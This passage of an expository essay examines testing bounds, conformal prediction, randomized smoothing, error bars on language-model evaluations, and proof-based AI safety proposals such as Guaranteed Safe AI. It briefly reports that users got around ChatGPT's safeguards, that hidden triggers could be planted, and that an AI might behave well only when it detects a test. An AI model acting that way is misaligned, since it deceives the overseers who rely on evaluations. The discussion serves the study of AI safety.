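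Bensalem and colleagues don't expect a network to get a statistical guarantee by itself, since attackers can find its failures. They propose pairing it with a runtime monitor, a second program that checks every input and can reject the network's decision. The monitor groups past inputs by the features the network computed for them and draws a box around each group. It accepts the decision on a new input if the input's features fall in a box of good past decisions and rejects it if they fall in a box of bad ones. Rejecting every decision would make the system safe but useless. The past cases in each box give a bound on the error rate there, and a second bound covers how often future inputs will fall in any of the boxes. They left combining the two bounds for future work, so in 2023 the guarantee described as "achievable" in their title was still a proposal.

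### Tests as experiments

The philosopher Nicola Angius compares software tests with scientific experiments. *The problem of justification of empirical hypotheses in software testing* (Angius, 2014) treats a specification as involving a hypothesis about how the program behaves, which testers try to refute by running the program on inputs likely to expose a failure. *Computational idealizations in software intensive science* (Angius, 2014) adds that nobody can test every path through a large program, and relates this to the problem of enumerative induction, the step from observed instances to a general law.

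The comparison between testing software and testing a scientific hypothesis has limits. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* points out, scientists who refute a hypothesis revise the hypothesis, while engineers who find a bug revise the program. For a network, this usually means more training, which changes the weights. The earlier tests were therefore run on a different function, and counting them as evidence about the new one requires a further ampliative step.

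The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. This holds for the universal claim that a program works on every input, since it could still fail on an input that nobody tested.

Rate claims are different because testing can discredit competing hypotheses. Suppose a network fails on at least one input in 1,000. The chance that it passes 10,000 random tests is then at most 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000, so 10,000 clean tests make that hypothesis very hard to maintain. Each test is an attempt at refutation in Angius's sense, but the hypothesis being refuted is that the failure rate is high.

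### A bound from tests without failures

Let *p* be the network's failure rate under the test distribution, and suppose that the tester draws *n* inputs independently. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester chooses a share α of repeated samples that may mislead, often 0.05, and finds the rate *u* at which a clean run has exactly that chance:

(1 − *u*)^*n* = α, so *u* = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

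After *n* tests without a failure, the tester reports that the failure rate is at most *u*. This report is false only if the true rate *p* is greater than *u*, and in that case the chance of a clean run was below α. So whatever the true rate is, the procedure gives this false report in at most a share α of repeated samples. The same reasoning applies if *k* of the tests fail, but the bound is then the rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have probability α. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published this general method in 1934.

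For large *n*, α^(1/*n*) is close to 1 + ln(α)/*n*, so *u* is close to −ln(α)/*n*. With α = 0.05, −ln(α) is 2.996, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. A hundred tests without a failure give a bound of 3 per cent, and 10,000 give 0.03 per cent. One failure among the *n* tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

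Raising the confidence level to 99.9 per cent increases the numerator only from 3 to 6.9, so the tester needs little more than twice as many tests for the same bound. But a bound ten times lower always takes ten times as many tests, which makes very low rates impractical to establish by testing.

### From the theorem to the network

The claim that the procedure errs in at most a fraction α of samples follows deductively from probability theory, whatever is being tested. The tester's conclusion that this network fails on at most three inputs in 10,000 is ampliative, because a sample with no failures is possible at any failure rate below 1. A conclusion about next month's inputs also needs the premise that they come from the distribution the tester sampled.

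The 95 per cent applies to the procedure and not the conclusion, as in Peirce's account of sampling. To give the conclusion a probability we need a prior, an assumption about how likely each failure rate was before the tests. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely, then after *n* clean tests the probability that the rate exceeds *u* is (1 − *u*)^(*n*+1), which is almost the same as before. Under the same assumption, the chance that the next input succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is the tide formula, and Peirce's objection to it still applies. Angius describes software reliability metrics as Bayesian confirmation of this kind, in which each new run changes the probability of a hypothesis about the program.

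The theorem also covers only a single test of a network chosen in advance. A team might have twenty candidate networks, each with a failure rate just above three in 10,000 and so nearly a 5 per cent chance of passing all 10,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one network passes is about 64 per cent. If the team then releases a network that passed and quotes the 95 per cent bound for it, it makes an error that a reader of the certificate cannot detect. The team should test the chosen network again on fresh inputs.

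### A failure that 10,000 samples usually miss

The small network from the previous section returned *y* = ReLU(*s*) − ReLU(*s* − 1), with *s* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and both inputs between 0 and 1. A short proof showed that *y* never exceeds 1, and the specification allowed up to 1.5. Now add a third unit:

*y* = ReLU(*s*) − ReLU(*s* − 1) + 100 · ReLU(*s* − 1.99).

Nothing changes while *s* is at most 1.99. Above that, *y* = 1 + 100(*s* − 1.99), which exceeds 1.5 when *s* exceeds 1.995. The failures fill a triangle in the corner of the square where both inputs are close to 1. Its two short sides have length 0.005, so its area is 0.005²/2 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. If inputs are spread evenly over the square, one in 80,000 fails.

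A tester who draws 10,000 inputs uniformly at random misses the triangle with probability (1 − 1.25 × 10⁻⁵)^10,000, or about 88 per cent. In that case, the tester reports a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁴. This bound is true, since the actual rate is 24 times lower, but a report that the network satisfies the specification would be false. The tester would need about 240,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

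A verifier finds the failure by working through the cases. When all three units are active, *y* = *s* − (*s* − 1) + 100(*s* − 1.99) = 100*s* − 198. This is largest at *s* = 2, so the counterexample is the point (1, 1), where *y* = 2. A search that follows the slope of *y* could easily miss this point, because *y* is exactly 1 for every *s* between 1 and 1.99, so the slope there is zero.

Whether the bound or the counterexample is more useful depends on where the inputs come from. If the inputs are spread evenly and an occasional failure does little harm, the bound may be all the user needs, and they could not learn from the counterexample alone that failures are rare. If someone can choose the inputs, the low failure rate offers no protection, because (1, 1) is one of the first points an attacker would try.

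### Conformal prediction

The rule of three needs a specification that divides outputs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Conformal prediction works in the other direction: the user states how often outputs may exceed a limit, and the method finds the limit from a sample. It starts from a score, a number that measures how badly a case turned out, such as the size of the network's error. The tester collects *n* scores, chooses a share α of future cases that may exceed the limit, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The limit is the score in position

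*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 scores and α = 0.05, *k* is 95, so the limit is the 95th smallest score. (If *k* comes out larger than *n*, the sample is too small to give any limit.)

To prove this, we sort the next score in with the *n* old ones. Exchangeability means that the order of the cases carries no information, so the next score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the sorted list. Its chance of landing in one of the lowest *k* places is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α (95/100 in the example). Ties can only raise this chance. The proof does not depend on how the network works or how the scores are distributed.

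For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Given a new input, the method returns every label whose score is within the limit. This set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α, and it usually contains several labels if the input is ambiguous. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but the sets are then large.

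That probability is an average over inputs. Suppose nine tenths of a hospital's scans come from adults and one tenth from children. A method whose sets contain the correct diagnosis for every adult but for no child has 90 per cent coverage. That figure would badly mislead a doctor treating a child. The hospital can apply the rule to each group separately if it has enough cases of each, but it can't do this for every possible kind of patient.

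The probability is also an average over the samples the tester might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give a limit that too many future cases exceed. If the tester uses the largest of *n* scores as the limit, the next score exceeds it with a probability of at most 1/(*n* + 1) on average. The 95 per cent confidence bound on how often future scores exceed that limit is about 3/*n*. This is about three times as large because it must hold for 95 per cent of possible samples, not just on average across them.

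Some reachability tools use the same idea. Reachability analysis normally computes a region that contains every output the network can produce from a given domain. A conformal tool draws inputs from the domain, runs the network, fits a region to some of the outputs and uses the others to calculate how far to enlarge it. The enlarged region will contain the next sampled output with a stated probability. The tool can handle networks too large for exact analysis because it only has to run them.

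On the network with three units, such a tool could draw 10,000 inputs and report the largest output. In about 61 per cent of runs, no input has *s* above 1.99, so the tool reports a limit of 1, although *y* exceeds 1 on one input in 20,000 and reaches 2. Averaged over runs, the next output exceeds the reported limit with a probability of at most one in 10,001. A verifier that reported a limit of 1 would be unsound, but the same report is consistent with the conformal guarantee if the user understands "contains" to mean "contains nearly always". Exchangeability is a safe premise for further inputs from the same generator, because the tool generates its own inputs. For inputs from anywhere else, such as a shifted deployment distribution, it is an empirical premise that may well be false.

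### Randomized smoothing

Local robustness is a claim about every image near a given one, so sampling those images cannot establish it. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter instead use samples to certify a different classifier, *g*, built from any base network *f*. For an image *x*, the smoothed classifier *g* returns the class that *f* is most likely to give after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value.

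Suppose that *f* gives noisy copies of *x* the class A with probability at least *p*, and that *p* is more than one half. The theorem states that *g* returns A for every image whose distance from *x* is less than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point with a share *p* of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. For *p* = 0.84 it is about 1, so the radius is about σ.

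The proof considers what happens when the image is moved by some change δ. The noisy copies of the old and new images form two overlapping clouds. We know only that *f* returns A on at least a share *p* of the old cloud. Cohen and colleagues showed that, of all *f* with this property, the one that returns A least often on the new cloud divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It returns A on the new cloud with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − |δ|/σ), where |δ| is the length of the change. This probability is above one half exactly when |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Every other *f* with this property returns A at least as often, so the theorem holds for a network of any size and design.

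Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on an estimate. The procedure classifies 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most likely class, then classifies 100,000 more to find a lower bound on that class's probability, with α = 0.001. As *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) notes, this is the Clopper–Pearson bound again. If all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower bound on *p* is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ, which Cohen and colleagues round to 4σ. The certified radius grows very slowly with more samples. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies, all given the same class, even if *f* returned that class for every image and the true radius was infinite.

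In a smoothing certificate, the radius thus follows deductively from *p*, but the claim that *p* is at least 0.99993 is ampliative because it rests on a sample. This ampliative step is much safer than most. Someone who tests a car's network on street scenes has to hope that future streets resemble the sample, while the certifier here generates the noise and knows its distribution. Apart from faults in the software, the only remaining risk is the 0.1 per cent chance of an unlucky sample. Across 50,000 images certified this way, up to 50 certificates could be expected to be false.

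Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, when no other certified defence had worked at that scale. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67 per cent of the test photographs correctly, and they certified 49 per cent as both correct and robust within a distance of 0.5. With σ = 1, they could certify a distance of 3, but only for 12 per cent of photographs, and accuracy fell to 44 per cent. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 pixel values by eight brightness levels each. They also compared smoothing with a method by Wong and colleagues that gives deterministic proofs. With the same small network design, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest distances.

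Certification with this method is slow. *RRISE* (2026) puts the work for 50,000 ImageNet photographs at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The certificate also applies to *g*, not *f*, and a deployed system can only approximate *g* by sampling. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, predictions from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the system gave no answer for 12 per cent of photographs because no class had a clear enough lead. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1 per cent. An attacker can make the system fail to answer far more often by nudging an image towards a point where two classes are nearly tied.

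Finally, the radius cannot be improved without looking inside the network. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change longer than *R*, some base network fits everything the certifier knows but makes *g* change its answer. To rule out that possibility, the certifier would need to know something about the network's structure, which is what a verifier uses.

### Error bars on language model evaluations

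Developers assess language models mainly with evaluations, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They long reported the scores without any measure of uncertainty. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) of Anthropic proposed treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen "super-population". The score on *n* questions then estimates the score on the whole population. If the share of correct answers is *m*, the standard error, which measures how much the score would vary from one draw to another, is √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*), and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of *m*. A model that answers 80 per cent of 500 questions correctly has an interval of about 76.5 to 83.5 per cent.

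The ampliative step enters with the super-population. In the unit-square example, a program drew the inputs from a distribution the tester had specified. Benchmark builders write or collect their questions and rarely draw them at random. Miller calls the super-population hypothetical. An error bar therefore shows how much the score could have varied by chance with the choice of questions, assuming they were drawn at random, but not whether the questions resemble what users will ask.

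Some of the noise arises because the model may answer the same question differently each time. Asking every question several times and averaging the results reduces this part. In an example by Miller where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, four answers per question halve the variance of the score, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. When two models answer the same questions, analysing the difference on each question is better than comparing the two totals, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models and that shared variation cancels out.

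Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. Specialised benchmarks often have too few questions for this approximation, sometimes fewer than a hundred. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that if a model gets every question right (*m* = 1), the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, which would imply that the model never fails. By contrast, after 20 correct answers out of 20, the exact calculation from earlier gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 14 per cent on the failure rate.

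Bowyer and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of evaluations with known true scores to see how often the intervals fail. With 100 questions, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true score 92.5 per cent of the time, and less often with fewer questions. They accept the CLT for benchmarks with thousands of questions. For smaller ones, they recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximate formula from 1927, or a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming every score is equally likely. They advise against the Clopper–Pearson interval because it is usually wider than necessary.

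That advice suits model comparison better than safety certification. After *n* tests without a failure, the one-sided Wilson bound at 95 per cent is about 2.7/*n*, slightly below the exact 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were 2.8/*n*, about 6 per cent of samples would show no failures, and the Wilson bound would be false for all of them. That exceeds the 5 per cent error rate promised to the certificate's user. An exact bound stays within 5 per cent at every failure rate, but it is wider.

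All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, which is often false. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat the passages as the independent draws and allow for correlation within each one. For an Anthropic model on DROP, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many questions, all independent. The rule of three needs the same correction. If 10,000 prompts are really 100 prompts in 100 wordings each, and wording doesn't affect whether the model fails, then a run with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 per cent, not 0.03 per cent.

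Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much this matters on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing names and numbers. Each simulated evaluation had 100 problems, drawn from between 10 and 100 templates. The next table shows how much the score varied between draws and how often two kinds of nominal 95 per cent interval contained the true score.

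| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the naive interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The naive intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row because their formula uses the number of problems, not the number of templates. With ten templates, they missed the true score about half the time. A standard formula from survey research predicts these misses. The variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*v* − 1)ρ, where *v* is the number of problems from each source and ρ is the correlation between problems from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for this benchmark, so ten problems per template multiply the variance by 7.7, and the 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones.

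Resampling whole templates helps, but it fails when there are few of them. Qiu found the extreme case in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. When all 40 tasks in an evaluation came from one project, intervals based on resampling projects never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that clustered standard errors gave the wrong coverage in small evaluations, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave the right coverage. Qiu corrected the intervals by estimating ρ from other systems' published results on the same tasks and widening them to match. The widened intervals contained the true score 94 to 95 per cent of the time, even with a single project. This correction assumes that the new system's results vary between projects about as much as those of earlier systems did.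 Qiu found that systems differ considerably in this respect, so the correction is reliable for a typical system but not for every one.

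## The case for proving safety relative to a model of the world

A proof about a network establishes facts about its outputs, and sampling estimates how often it fails on inputs like those in the sample. The turbine's owner, however, wants to know whether the tower will stay up. Some researchers propose to prove such claims by adding to the premises a world model, which is a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings.

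### From outputs to outcomes

Suppose the strain on the turbine's tower is the actual wind speed *w* times the load, and the tower can bear a strain of 1.2. The network *f* sets the load from the gauge's reading *r*, so the strain is *w* · *f*(*r*). Nobody can bound the strain by studying *f* alone, because nothing in *f* connects *r* with *w*.

Now add the premise that the reading is never more than 0.1 away from the true wind speed. The load is never above 1, so in any wind up to 1.1 the strain is at most 1.1. In a stronger wind of 1.1 + *t*, the reading is at least 1 + *t*, the load is at most 1 − *t*, and the strain is at most

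(1.1 + *t*)(1 − *t*) = 1.1 − 0.1*t* − *t*²,

which is below 1.1. If the premise is true, the tower is safe in every wind from 0 to 2. But if the gauge ices over again and sticks at 0.9 while the wind blows at 2, the strain reaches 1.8.

A more cautious model would allow for ice. It could let the gauge show any reading, without assigning probabilities to the readings. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. A reading of 1 in a wind of 2 then gives a strain of 2, so the property is false in the model. Alternatively, the model could give the fault a probability, which is the Bayesian approach. If the reading is off by more than 0.1 in at most one hour in 1,000, then the strain exceeds 1.2 in at most one hour in 1,000. That theorem is useful, but somebody has to find out how often gauges ice over.

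### Proof as a means of control

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only sure way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work. However intelligent a system is, it cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Since checking a proof takes little computation, people could have an AI they distrust write both a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, then run the program only if a small trusted checker accepts the proof. Software that comes with its own proof is called proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis.

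Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to machines. Processors would run code only if it came with a proof, and secure chips in drones, robots and laboratory equipment would check a formal rule before the device acts. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. The design program, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage.

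They don't expect the code that carries these proofs to be a neural network, since the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify. Networks would learn useful algorithms, and other tools would turn those algorithms into ordinary code. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI.

A proof that a piece of DNA is safe would need premises about what DNA does in a human body, and no proof checker can test those premises.

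### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave proposals of this kind a common name and structure. The paper's seventeen authors included Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A Guaranteed Safe AI system needs a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few.

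The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of that bound that converges on the correct value as the verifier does more computation. Such an estimate can still be wrong when the computation stops, so their term "guaranteed" covers more than proof.

They rank world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table shows the two scales side by side, but a level on one doesn't correspond to the same level on the other.

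| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | Human judges rely on intuition |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties |
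| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logical formulas that rely on neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | Specifications that AI assembles from parts people have audited |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in every context |

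The local robustness proofs described earlier are at level 5 for the world model, because they concern only a network's inputs and outputs and hold whatever the world is like. But their specifications are only at level 3. A rule against harming people needs a much richer specification and a model of what causes harm. One system can mix levels, for instance by combining a rigorous model of its sensors with a weaker model of the people around it.

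Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and some self-driving cars. For harder cases, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write them as programs that people can read, or that a learning system could infer a probability distribution over many candidate theories. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. Instead, the model could list a set of things a person might do, and the verifier would have to prove that the specification holds for all of them. The model then wouldn't need to predict which one the person will do, but if the set is too wide, the verifier won't be able to prove anything useful.

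### Why its proponents think testing is not enough

Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A developer could also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard for testers to find. A system might also detect a test and behave well only during it.

They do accept that testing can support a quantitative claim. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, they suggest, it probably fails less than once per million miles. This is generous, since a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of a clean run. They worry more that after the test, other drivers may become more aggressive towards such cars as those drivers get used to them.

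They give bridge building as an example of what theory can achieve. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but as engineers came to understand structures better, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is good evidence for models in general but weaker evidence for proof, since engineers also had to measure the strength of steel and the weight of traffic, and they build in safety margins because their models are imperfect.

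### How much uncertainty a model can carry

An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and they give a simple formula. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the real system meets the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

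This is helpful because it turns a vague doubt about the model into a number, but the number can be demanding. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the formula guarantees only about 37 per cent. A controller that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps a year, so a guarantee of 99 per cent for one year requires an ε of about three in ten billion. If observation were the only support for that figure, the rule of three would require about 9.4 billion steps without an error in the model, or nearly 300 years on one machine. (The formula is pessimistic, since it counts every error in the model as a violation, and many errors do no harm.)

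They also argue that an AI can only be a serious danger to humanity if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate models of the world are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a safety proof needs a model that is right about everything the system might do, while a planner needs one that is right only about the plan it chooses, and it can correct its course along the way.

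Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, they say, then presumably nobody can ensure it at all. The point about explicitness is a good one, but some assumptions are much weaker than others. Someone who has watched a thousand identical pumps run for ten years needs no theory of pumps to estimate how often the next one will fail, as long as it is like the others. They would need a model to say anything about a pump of a new design, or about a system that is trying to deceive them.

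### What ARIA kept and dropped

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was meant to be the largest test of these ideas. It began in mid-2024, with David Dalrymple as its first director, and is due to end in 2027. It aimed to show that the most capable AI could do valuable work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that blocks any output without a guarantee.

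In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing the plan: AI had advanced faster than expected, and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. In an interview ARIA (2025) published in November, a member of the programme's leadership said they now expected many of the capabilities in question to arrive soon by default. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page names Nora Ammann, who helped run the programme from the start, as his successor.

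The programme will apply its tools first to cybersecurity, and later perhaps to electricity grids, medical devices and scientific models. Ammann's thesis describes plans much more than results. It presents no working system with a guarantee about its effects in the world, and its best evidence that verified software survives attack comes from an older American military programme. That programme put verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, on real vehicles such as a manned helicopter, and the components withstood expert attackers' attempts to break in.

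### Fetzer's argument

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer published an attack on the whole idea of proving programs correct, under the title *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. His argument has four steps:

1. A proof of correctness is about an abstract program, which runs on an ideal machine whose behaviour follows from its definition.
2. A running program is a physical process in a particular computer.
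3. Claims about what a physical process will do are empirical. We can deduce them only from premises that are themselves partly empirical.
4. So no proof can guarantee how a running program will perform.

He concluded that verification as a general and completely reliable way to guarantee performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson and David Gries, wrote an angry letter to the journal complaining that Fetzer had misrepresented their field, which did not claim to make physical machines infallible. Avra Cohn, who had worked on proofs about a British microprocessor called Viper, made a point similar to Fetzer's, that such a proof relates one description of a chip to another, not to the chip itself.

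Verification researchers also proposed a practical answer: prove more of the system correct, including the compiler, which might introduce errors, and the processor design. Researchers have since done both. This removes many possible sources of faults, but the proof always relies on a description of the hardware that has to match the physical chip.

Fetzer's first three steps are hard to dispute, and his critics mostly didn't. Whether the fourth follows depends on the meaning of "guarantee". If it means certainty, he is right, but then no bridge or medicine has a guarantee either. If it means a very good reason for confidence, the fourth step doesn't follow, because the premises of a proof can be very well supported. One of them is usually that the processor carries out its instructions as described, and every program run on that type of processor has tested this. The conclusion of a valid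 argument is at least as probable as its premises taken together, so if a proof has ten empirical premises and each is 99 per cent likely, its conclusion is at least 90 per cent likely.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a recent example of this risk. It reports an attempt to break a version of zlib, a widely used compression program, that came with a proof in the proof language Lean. Fuzzing, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs, exposed a buffer overflow, a classic security hole. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that a compiled Lean program needs to run, and the proof had assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

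### Applying the argument to AI

Engineers make a processor to fit its description and throw away the chips that don't fit, but nobody made the human body or the economy that way. For similar reasons, Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal guarantees for AI will not extend far into the physical world. Proofs are about symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. A prediction also requires measurements of the starting conditions, which nobody can make precisely enough for the threats that matter most.

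Omohundro replied that we do have the rules. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the standard model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), had earlier objected to this kind of claim, warning that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. This seems a fairly minor worry for machines on Earth, and Dalrymple and colleagues sensibly suggest having the specification forbid the system from leaving the conditions where the theories are known to work.

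Getting from those theories to a usable model is a much bigger problem. Engineers go from particles to fluids or living cells through a series of approximations, and rely on measurements to choose them. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect physics would not be enough, since whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

Omohundro's better reply was that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be provably safe, just as programmers can avoid writing programs that are impossible to analyse. This works well for locks, chips and cryptographic software. A programmer may be able to prove that a program resists attack, because the proof concerns only that program. But, as one commenter pointed out, proving that it will never harm anything else, for example by triggering an unknown bug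 in a distant database, would require a model of everything it might touch. Omohundro then described his aim more narrowly, as making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds raised related objections in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. He stressed that he likes formal verification and wants it among the safety methods in use, but he thinks its advocates claim too much. He argued that a network with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify usefully, and that its arithmetic differs from the real-number arithmetic that a proof may assume. He also argued that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather advocates spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

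He was especially critical of the idea that DNA synthesisers should require a proof that a sequence is safe for humans. He said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material already inside us does. A synthesiser could more plausibly prove that an order matches nothing on a list of known pathogens, which would be useful but wouldn't show that the sequence is safe.

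Despite his title, Hatfield-Dodds agrees with the proponents that a proof cannot show that its own world model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues claim safety only relative to a world model, and Omohundro speaks of stopping a specified class of attackers from violating specified criteria. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can build models good enough to make the conditional conclusion worth the effort. The answer is probably different for a chip than for a human population.

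### Have proofs become cheap?

Tegmark and Omohundro also predicted that AI would make it routine to prove operating systems like seL4 correct, a task that had taken people what the two called "gargantuan effort". This prediction did not depend on models of the world. The best evidence for it when they wrote was that AI systems had proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in a standard collection in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022.

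Later progress has mostly borne them out. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by a practitioner at a formal methods company, found that Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to manage the project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* has since reported a far larger result, a 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem that Claude agents wrote in 11 days. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, and the work succeeded only on a platform that tracked which statements depended on which. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus has settled open mathematical problems with proofs that a computer checked.

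In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reported that he had worked with Claude and that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in it. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, an independent rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced the proof file byte for byte, and two separately written checkers accepted the whole proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt thought it extremely likely to be correct, though no human understood it yet.

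This is very close to Tegmark and Omohundro's idea that people can trust a proof checker without having to trust the AI. But the Riemann Hypothesis is short, mathematicians agreed long ago on how to state it, and proving it requires no premises about the physical world. The claim that an AI will not harm anyone has no short, agreed statement, and proving it would require such premises.

### AI-written proofs about software

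Software falls between mathematics and the physical world. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library in Rust and proving properties of the code as its engineers actually write it. The slides quote Son Ho of that team: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Amazon already uses a verified Lean component in a service that protects people's privacy in shared data.

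In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, as РБК-Украина reported in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Claude turned fuzz tests that programmers had already written for these libraries into mathematical specifications. It then wrote proofs that 239 entry points, the places where other software calls a library, would not cause a crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked each proof against its specification.

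The proofs concern compiled machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The need for that trust was one of the gaps between proof and machine that Fetzer's critics set out to close. The proofs don't carry over to the same library compiled for a different type of processor, because the machine code is different.

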